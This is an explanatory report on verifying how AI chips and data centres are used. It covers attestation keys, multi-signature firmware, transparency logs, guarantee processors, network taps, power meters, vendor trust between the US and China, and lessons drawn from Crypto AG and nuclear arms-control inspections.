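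Google announced in 2025 that the chipmaker Nuvoton had begun manufacturing OpenTitan, with Chromebook laptops among the first products. The four companies behind Caliptra say they intend to build it into data-centre chips, but there appears to be little public documentation of an accelerator on sale in which it holds the attestation key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentioned both designs in April 2026 only as candidates for a future guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA's leading chips had a general management processor instead of a dedicated security module. *Technical Options* adds that some of the security logic on NVIDIA's small internal processors appears to have a formal proof behind it, but outsiders cannot reproduce that proof without access to the design.

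### Keys and endorsements from the inspecting party

The inspecting party can add a secret that the vendor never had. Let S be the secret that the vendor provisioned and e a random number added later. The chip computes

S′ = HMAC(S, e)

and derives a second signing key from S′. As with the combined secrets described earlier, a thief would need both, and the vendor's database contains only S. Caliptra's published specification provides for something similar, by letting an owner add random bits to the chip's fuses after manufacture.

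In the safety-evaluation case, the owner is the laboratory, so the inspecting party would have to take over this step before delivery. Ideally, the chip would generate e itself under supervision, so that nobody has a copy. The inspecting party must also record the new public key directly instead of relying on a certificate signed with the old key, because anyone who knew S could sign such a certificate for a key of their own.

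Adding a second secret to the chip removes the need to assume that no copy of the vendor's secret survives. It does require assuming that the enrolment was honest, and it still relies on the chip to protect both secrets and report its software accurately. If a chip has no space for a second secret, the inspecting party can only endorse the existing key, which guards against a dishonest certificate authority but not against copied keys.

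*Technical Options* proposes dividing the endorsement as well. Each party that monitors the manufacture of a batch would publish its own table of device keys. Outsiders could compare the tables to detect an invented chip, unless every party listed it. This needs no new cryptography, but each party must have somebody at the factory.

### Firmware that needs several signatures

A chip can reject an update unless k out of n named parties have signed it. *Technical Options* gives a short program that hashes the firmware, ignores duplicate and unknown signers, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. The required number could vary with the stakes, so that replacing all the firmware might need a large majority, while changing one setting within agreed limits might need only a few signatures. An update that changes who must approve later updates should presumably need the most.

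The table assumes that each signer independently has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest or losing its key, and a separate 5 per cent chance of being unavailable or refusing a good fix.

| Signatures required | Chance that a malicious update passes | Chance that a good fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

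Requiring everyone's signature gives the best protection against a malicious update, but it would often leave known flaws in chips unfixed. Requiring three of five signatures is much better than relying on a single signer, both for blocking malicious updates and for getting flaws fixed.

These figures assume that the signers judge the firmware for themselves. If four of them sign whatever the vendor sends, the chip checks five signatures but only one company has examined the firmware. Each signer should at least compile the source code independently and confirm that it gets the same hash. The regulator also has to trust the permanent code that counts the signatures, which the vendor writes.

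Multi-party signing is standard cryptography, and Caliptra's specification already provides for the owner's signature alongside the vendor's. No accelerator on sale is known to let a regulator become a required signer. Adding one would require the vendor's cooperation and probably a new generation of chips.

### Public logs

An append-only log lets outsiders see what a vendor has signed. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to watch the companies that certify websites. They generally work like this:

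1. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. It signs and publishes that final hash.
2. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the few hashes needed to recompute the final one. A log with a million entries needs about 20, or 640 bytes.
3. When the log grows, the operator proves in a similar way that the old log is the beginning of the new one, so it cannot quietly delete an entry.
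4. Independent witnesses compare the final hashes, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

In September 2015, Google found in such logs that a company owned by Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it was an internal test and dismissed the employees responsible. The log did not prevent the certificate from being signed, but the discovery led to further investigation, and Chrome eventually stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

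A log of firmware and chip certificates could work the same way, provided the verifier rejects anything not in it. A vendor that wanted to help one laboratory cheat would have to publish the evidence. The regulator would no longer have to assume that the vendor signs nothing in secret, but it would have to assume that somebody studies the entries, because a hash in a log does not reveal what the firmware does.

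The log's protection also depends on how the chip identifies its firmware. Under DICE, malicious firmware would need a new certificate, which would appear in the log. If the attestation evidence gives only a version number, the vendor could give a second program the same number and leave it out of the log. In either case, copying a device key adds no new entry, because the key's certificate is already in the log. *Technical Options* notes that proving a party has not signed something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

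Transparency logs are among the more mature ways to reduce trust in one vendor. Apple uses one for its Private Cloud Compute software, and a regulator could require one from a chip vendor without waiting for new hardware.

### Independent verifiers

A regulator can also check attestation evidence itself instead of relying on the vendor's online verification service. To do this, it runs a verifier that uses the vendor's certificates and reference values but applies the regulator's own policy. Free software for this exists, including Veraison, a project that began at the chip designer Arm. Two organisations could check the same evidence and investigate any disagreement.

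A regulator that verifies attestations itself doesn't have to assume that the vendor's service treats every customer alike. But it must be able to keep its software and lists up to date, which is a burden for a small agency. It should also keep the raw evidence as well as the verdict, so that when a vendor discloses a flaw, the regulator can find the attestations that came from vulnerable versions.

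Independent verification is probably the easiest remedy to adopt now, but it doesn't reduce the vendor's power over keys and firmware. If the vendor has certified a false key, independent verifiers will all accept it.

### Six layers of verification

Every remedy described so far relies on the AI chip to report on itself. Baker and colleagues also look for evidence from other sources. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they describe six verification layers that they consider largely independent. Their work has not been formally peer-reviewed. The table gives the main weakness they see in each layer.

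| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | Severe, unsolved hardware security problems |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate the total computation, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Limited precision and unsolved technical problems |
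| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | States look for violations themselves | Results are hard for other countries to check |

A full version of each layer should be able to detect violations without the others. The layers can also protect one another, since tampering with chips requires people who might disclose it. An AI project can involve hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, for example. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved and weaken the layers that depend on staff.

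They argue that the on-chip layer gives the clearest view because a chip has direct access to the code and data it processes. Outside devices have to infer them, which leaves room for error and evasion. On-chip checks can also keep the model confidential, and some of the necessary features are already common.

Baker and colleagues' main argument against on-chip verification is that the same chip does the work and checks it. Anyone who wants better security must therefore change or delay the whole product, while customers mostly pay for speed. Baker and colleagues also cite a poor security record, including Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities reported in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Security academics told the researchers that hardware companies rarely hire leading outside experts to attack their products. Flaws in the circuits are usually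 permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The inspecting party must also rely on suppliers and operators it does not trust. The researchers conclude that on-chip verification will probably remain open to circumvention unless there is a major effort to secure it, though they allow that existing features might turn out to be secure enough.

In principle, a laboratory could prove some claims mathematically, without special hardware. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, says such proofs still require far too much computation for AI. That leaves separate devices as the main technical alternative.

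### A guarantee processor outside the AI chip

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a detailed proposal for such a device. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) introduced it as a way for governments to be sure that nobody could break their rules. The British research agency ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, and Aarne and Petrie wrote the third part.

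In the main design, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through a component called the interlock. The guarantee processor described earlier reads them there and signs a certificate if the work is compliant. A protected enclosure surrounds everything so that the owner cannot run a cable around the interlock. The design treats the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's vendor doesn't have to disclose much about it.

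For example, interlocks might count the computation behind a model. Suppose chip X performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip Y, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If each message carried only a running total, X would add Y's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. To avoid this double counting, each interlock keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that could have contributed, and sends it with the data. X then has entries of 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. *Technical Options* estimates that a list of a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

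The interlock still needs a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. Taking this count from the accelerator's internal counters would bring back the trust that the design is meant to remove. Estimating it from power use would avoid this but be less accurate. The guarantee processor could also repeat some of the accelerator's work. Ideally, according to *Technical Options*, it would be powerful enough to check one of the 192 main computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

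FlexHEG removes much of the need to trust the accelerator's security features, but it adds the assumptions that the guarantee processor is trustworthy, the enclosure holds, and no data can bypass the interlock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the single processor a single point of failure and says published work has not addressed how much it would slow the accelerator. *Technical Options* itself says states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though it cannot estimate the cost per device.

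An early version might use a modified network card, since network cards already handle a server's traffic. The operator can sometimes choose a card from a different manufacturer than the accelerator's, as Amazon does in some of its NVIDIA systems. This choice matters because NVIDIA also makes network cards, and if one vendor supplied both devices, the regulator would still have to trust that vendor alone.

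In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first systems would combine such cards with existing confidential computing, locks, seals and cameras. The paper acknowledges that these systems would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because their chips would have been made without international supervision. Factory oversight of the kind described above would come later.

Progress so far is modest. *Technical Options* mentions one prototype, which uses detailed power measurements. It suggests a programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million, produce a tamper-evident enclosure in one to three years, and take 10 to 40 person-years to design the processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still places this type of mechanism among those that require research and have no working prototypes. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million for FlexHEG research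 in 2024, well below the cost of the proposed programme.

### Network taps without a shared processor

A simpler place for a tap is the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway there that doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

1. All traffic passes through the gateway. It overwrites the parts of each message's addressing information in which the laboratory could hide data, and releases messages on a fixed schedule.
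2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. The laboratory keeps the contents.
3. The inspecting party later picks some hashes at random. The laboratory sends the matching contents to a protected facility, which repeats the work and checks that it was as declared.

One way the gateway divides trust is through passive splitters in the optical cables, which give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The laboratory can confirm that only correct hashes leave, and the inspecting party can confirm that nobody has altered them. A splitter is a piece of glass with no software, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

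Second, the two sides generate random numbers together. The gateway needs these to overwrite the addressing information, but whoever chose them could use them to send hidden messages. Each side therefore picks a number, x or y, and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both and use

z = x ⊕ y

If either number is random and secret until the reveal, z is random too, so the laboratory and the inspecting party each need to trust only their own generator.

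If the laboratory has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much traffic there is.

The gateway does not yet exist as hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit data-centre link. They cite existing network equipment that performs similar tasks at full speed, and expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

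The largest known gap is in the AI's own answers, because repeated runs don't match exactly and the differences can hide information. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 processors could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would shrink this gap, and some AI software already does this under fixed conditions. Somebody also has to watch the building, because the gateway detects only results on their way out, not forbidden work inside, and is useless if the laboratory has another way to communicate.

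Taps between the chips inside a cluster would reveal more, but they are harder to build. Even a tap on one server's network connection could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to record only samples of the traffic. Confidential computing, one of the chip's own security features, can also encrypt this traffic, which would make the tap useless unless the laboratory shared the keys with a protected checking facility.

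### Power meters and repeated work

The sensor layer combines two checks. Trusted chips repeat random parts of the declared work to see whether the results are about right. Meters measure the cluster's power use, and the inspecting party compares it with what the declared work should need. An undeclared training run might show up as unexplained power use or as declared work that seems strangely slow.

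Power measurements are hard to falsify without changing the equipment, but they are imprecise. If the comparison has a 5 per cent margin of error, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about 580 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The error would therefore be tolerable for a rule about very large training runs, but not for one about small jobs such as removing a model's safeguards.

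If the inspecting party repeats the laboratory's work on the same model of chip, a backdoor in that model could affect both runs. Baker and colleagues suggest having the laboratory convert its code to run on chips the inspecting party trusts, which should give approximately the same results. Simulating the suspect chip in software is possible in principle, but an expert told them it could cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chip. They also say that a laboratory might be able to fake results that simple repetition would not catch, and that the tests for detecting this are still incomplete.

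*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use measurements of power, heat and network traffic to check how chips are used. If these did not give enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off, and inspectors would confirm that they were. This is expensive, but verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing.

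### Who makes the separate devices

Guarantee processors, taps and meters have vendors too. A meter that signs its readings needs a device key, and somebody has to provision and certify that key and supply the meter's firmware. A dishonest supplier could make the meter report false readings or spy on the laboratory. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security devices also have a poor record. The two outside layers may share a weakness, since both could send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis.

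Still, the problem should be easier to manage. The inspecting party can choose a supplier it trusts, which it cannot do for the laboratory's accelerators. Both sides can agree on one simple public design, because it contains few trade secrets and need not be the fastest on the market. The laboratory can scan samples for spying functions and physically limit what the devices transmit.

Some devices could use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. According to *Technical Options*, their regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot, and reviewers can examine the configuration publicly. The customer can also rearrange the configuration without changing what it does, so a factory would struggle to know in advance where to put a Trojan.

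Separate devices are also cheaper to replace than accelerators. If a tap cost $1,000 and each of 12,500 servers needed one, replacing them all would cost $12.5 million, compared with $3 billion for the 100,000 accelerators in those servers. The $1,000 price is a guess, but even at $10,000 per tap, a regulator that found a flaw could realistically demand a new version.

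## Agreements between states that trust different suppliers

A supplier that a US regulator trusts may be the one China is least willing to accept. Most vendors of advanced AI chips are American companies. A US regulator can question their engineers under oath and fine them for lying. The Chinese government can do neither, and it must consider that the US government may have asked the same companies for help. Americans would have the same problem if they had to rely on Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips.

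What each side fears depends on whose laboratory is under inspection and whose chips it uses.

| Laboratory | Chips | What the inspecting state fears | What the inspected state fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | The vendor helps a laboratory from its own country to forge attestations | Little from the chips, more from the inspectors |
| Chinese | American | The laboratory attacks chips in its possession | The chips leak secrets or stop working on orders from Washington |
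| Chinese | Chinese | The vendor helps a laboratory from its own country to forge attestations | Little from the chips, more from the inspectors |

The last row may soon matter most. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

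### What a home government can demand

A government can try to make a vendor sign special firmware. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI get around the passcode protections on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused publicly, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether Apple had to comply.

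Outsiders could follow that dispute because the order was public. But in February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud backups, under a law that forbids companies from revealing such orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. Huawei has argued that the law does not oblige it to install backdoors, but a foreign government cannot check what anyone has asked Huawei to do.

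A vendor's denial that it has obeyed a secret order gives a rival state very little reassurance. If the state thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the vendor had received such an order and obeyed it, the chance would still be 20 per cent after the denial, because a vendor that had obeyed and one that had received no order would both deny it. A vendor that had refused an order might not be free to say so.

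Export rules can openly change what a vendor supplies. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that NVIDIA expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and that AMD expected one of up to about $800 million from a similar restriction. If such a rule covered firmware fixes or certificates, a vendor might have to stop supporting chips that an agreement depended on.

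Governments also have informal influence over suppliers. NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, 11 days after he left. According to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". A Chinese official deciding whether to trust NVIDIA would notice this, although it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a chip.

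An intelligence service may not need the vendor's help to tamper with hardware. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed hidden devices in it and sent it on.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to the governments of more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. Greg Miller reported this in the Washington Post in February 2020, after working with German and Swiss broadcasters and drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

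The machines scrambled messages and the intended recipients could read them, so a customer running ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong. But the NSA had influenced the design of the ciphers so that it could sometimes break a message in seconds instead of months. In the terms used earlier, the agencies had weakened the keys without stealing any. The company also made secure versions for friendly governments.

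Most of the staff did not know that the company was deceiving its customers. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined in 1978, designed a cipher so strong that the NSA worried it could not read the messages. About 50 machines with her design were built before managers intervened. A vendor can evidently betray its customers even when it employs honest and capable engineers.

The company also survived suspicion. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. When he later spoke publicly about his suspicions, several countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The BND sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. This history weakens the argument that fear for its reputation will keep a vendor honest.

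Buying from a vendor in a neutral country did not protect the customers either. Swiss neutrality was part of the company's appeal, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993. The Soviet Union and China escaped because they suspected the company's links to the West and never bought from it. States looking for a neutral supplier of AI verification equipment would need to be able to inspect what it sold them.

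Crypto AG was a small private company, and a government would find it much harder to secretly own a listed company the size of NVIDIA. But the scheme needed the cooperation of only a few managers and designers, which a government might get without owning the company.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. The US government had just agreed to let NVIDIA resume selling the chip in China. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

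NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. A few days later, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August NVIDIA reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it.

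The public evidence does not support the accusation. The regulator has published no test results, and no independent researcher appears to have reported a hidden remote control in the H20. China also had a commercial motive for steering buyers towards its own chips. But NVIDIA could not prove its denial either, since any practical amount of testing can miss a dormant circuit.

Some of the regulator's suspicions about the US government were reasonable. In May 2025, US lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were added to the shipments and weren't part of NVIDIA's chips, but that distinction might not do much to reassure a buyer in China.

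A buyer can demand to inspect a supplier's equipment instead of relying on the supplier's denials. From 2010, engineers at a centre in Banbury, England, examined Huawei's telecommunications equipment for the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. British officials led the board that oversaw it. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in the equipment. The engineers found many flaws, but British officials did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state.

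In 2020 the UK banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for its 5G networks. New US export rules had forced Huawei to find other chip suppliers, and British officials said they could no longer be confident of managing the risks. Ten years of inspection had given the UK useful knowledge of Huawei's products, but a third country's export policy made much of it obsolete.

### Tracking chips after export

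The Chip Security Act would require vendors to report to their home government, at least about the location of chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft offers three methods: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies (apparently meaning written assurances), and signals from the chip itself.

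The bill is close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

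NVIDIA has meanwhile introduced its own location checks. When it announced the software now called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it said installation was optional. On 30 November 2026 it made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 graphics processors and supports inspections by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. NVIDIA will also visit sites in person. It has not disclosed any penalties for refusing the software.

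World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the system is neither a GPS receiver in the chip nor a remote off switch. The customer installs a small program on its servers, which collects basic information about the hardware and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system also uses communication delays to assess location. If a reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no further away than

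d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres, and so cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,800 kilometres away. A slow reply settles nothing, because a congested network also causes delays.

This check fails if the owner can copy the chip's key to another machine. The program also runs on a server that the customer controls, and a smuggler would not install it. A chip's absence from the system could still be a useful warning if NVIDIA knew which chips should be there.

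Supporters want the checks because export controls currently reveal little about where chips go after the first sale. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could implement it: "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA has now deployed its own software so widely that infeasibility seems a weak objection to basic location checks, though not to checks that must withstand a hostile owner.

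Chipmakers' security argument is stronger against some features than others. NVIDIA says there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, but a documented program that reports a chip's location is not secret, and buyers can examine what it transmits. A remote off switch is much more dangerous, because anyone who stole its key could shut down other people's data centres. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification mechanisms that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

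Importing states could benefit from verification if the alternative is a ban. Baker and colleagues argue that checks on how exported chips are used could replace sweeping restrictions on whole countries and would bring chip companies more revenue. The Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November 2026, so a data centre operator there might willingly report its location to keep its supply.

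The importing state would be giving a foreign company, and probably a foreign government, an inventory of its computing power. It would also have to worry about later changes, since NVIDIA's software went from optional to compulsory for some customers in about a year. One likely response to restrictions is for the state to make its own chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Trump, who was talking about limits on sales, as saying that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". US inspectors would then have to deal with chips from a vendor over which Washington has no authority.

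Many states would rather not choose between the US and China on AI. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an opinion article, describes two rival groups: Pax Silica, a US-led AI supply-chain initiative with 26 signatories, and a China-led AI organisation with 37 members. Kazakhstan has joined both, and Singapore wants its systems to work with both American and Chinese AI. Such states would have a practical interest in evidence that both groups accept.

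### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, but verification is not on the public agenda. After meeting Chinese officials on 20 September 2026, Bessent said the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

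Bessent listed the aims of the US-China AI dialogue in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* give much the same list: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping humans in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. None of these aims requires either side to let the other check anything.

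Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be particularly hard to verify with attestation, since a chip cannot measure whether an officer really considered a recommendation before approving it.

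Researchers outside government have gone further. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based respectively on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also ask how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up the development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other. If the official talks on testing produced an evaluation that both governments accepted, the two countries would at least have something worth verifying.

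### How arms controllers handled distrusted equipment

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Suppose a state has agreed to dismantle a warhead, and inspectors want to confirm that the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. A detailed measurement of its radiation would show this, but would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The host might rig a detector it supplied to approve a fake, while a detector supplied by the inspectors might record the secrets.

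An information barrier is a device that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria inside a closed box, and shows only a green or red light. To protect the host's secrets, the device must let no other information out, and the light must show the true result for inspectors to learn anything from it. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on systems of this kind for measuring plutonium from weapons programmes.

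The UK and Norway began to study the problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the UK to help it acquire any, so its inspectors must not learn how to build one. The two countries swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of "Torland", and British specialists played inspectors from the non-nuclear state of "Luvania". The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the exercise put no real secrets at risk. A second exercise, in the UK in December 2010, focused on how to admit inspectors to a sensitive site.

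The exercises suggested that inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could use seals, tags and controlled access to follow an object through dismantlement without learning the host's secrets. The two countries also jointly designed and built a working information barrier. The inspectors could establish that nobody had swapped the object after they first saw it, but it was harder for them to establish that it had been a real weapon at the start. A regulator has the same difficulty when a laboratory presents a model and says this is the model it will release. It was also hard to keep both countries confident in equipment that spent time in the host's custody.

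Joint design deals with part of that second difficulty, because both sides then know what every component is for. Random selection deals with another part:

1. The two sides agree on the full design, including the software, and build more devices than they need.
2. The inspectors choose at random which device goes into use.
3. Specialists from both sides take the others apart and compare them with the design.
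4. The device in use stays under seals from both sides. Afterwards the host keeps it, since it may contain traces of secret measurements.

With ten devices, of which the specialists open nine, a host that rigs one has a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors choose it for use, and a 90 per cent chance that it lands on the workbench. Rigging more devices does not help the host if the specialists recognise every rigged one. If they recognise each with a probability of only 50 per cent, a host that rigs k of the ten gets away with it with probability

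(k/10) × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹

which is still at most 10 per cent. As with the sampling of AI chips, though, none of this helps if the specialists cannot recognise the change at all.

Simpler chips are easier to examine. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a measuring device around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II. It has only a few thousand transistors. Its makers had no reason to expect that anyone would use it to inspect warheads decades later, so they are unlikely to have hidden a function in it to interfere with inspections.

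### What carries over to AI chips

The largest difference is that nuclear inspectors need to trust a detector that is separate from the warhead, while attestation relies on the AI chip under inspection to check itself. The detector can be small, slow and jointly built.

Joint design and random selection therefore carry over best to the separate devices and small shared clusters described earlier. The two sides could order 100 power meters built to a jointly approved design, use 20 chosen at random and take the rest apart. For a shared cluster, which needs real AI chips, inspectors could buy at random from commercial stock so that nobody could prepare special chips for them. They might also prefer chip models that vendors designed before negotiations began. Neither precaution would help against a general-purpose backdoor that a vendor had put in every chip.

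The accelerators themselves are too complex for the same approach. NVIDIA's H100 has more than ten million times as many transistors as the 6502, and the two sides would have to examine its firmware again after each security update, whereas a radiation detector can run the same agreed program for years. Inspectors would also have to rely on samples, because a single large cluster can hold 100,000 AI chips. Under an arms-control agreement they might check every item, since there are roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world.

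An information barrier for AI must also keep both sides' secrets, because the inspectors have test questions to protect. A trusted execution environment is meant to do this, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other could have influenced. A leak might also be worse than in the nuclear case. A state that learns part of a warhead's design must still obtain plutonium and build the weapon, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on the chips they already have.

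The British and Norwegian rehearsal, which used cobalt in place of plutonium, seems well worth copying. American and Chinese specialists could evaluate a small open model on jointly selected machines, treating its weights as if they were secret, and then swap roles. Neither side would lose anything if the weights leaked, and each would learn which claims the other's inspectors did not believe. The exercise would not need a treaty, although export rules might restrict which chips and tools the participants could share.

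Because chipmaking is concentrated in a few firms, inspectors need to watch only a small number of factories, and a requirement adopted by NVIDIA and TSMC would reach most advanced AI chips. But a state that distrusts those firms has few alternatives and is under strong pressure to build its own chips. If China succeeded, each side would depend on its own vendor for AI chips, as nuclear states depend on their own weapons laboratories. An agreement would then have to cover more factories, some of them closed to outsiders, but the two sides would have the same problem and could trade access on equal terms.

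*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature, and that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes them practical is shrinking. It cites an estimate that a mechanism for counting computation on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the mechanism would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035 on that estimate, and by then a rival state may need the chips that contain it far less.
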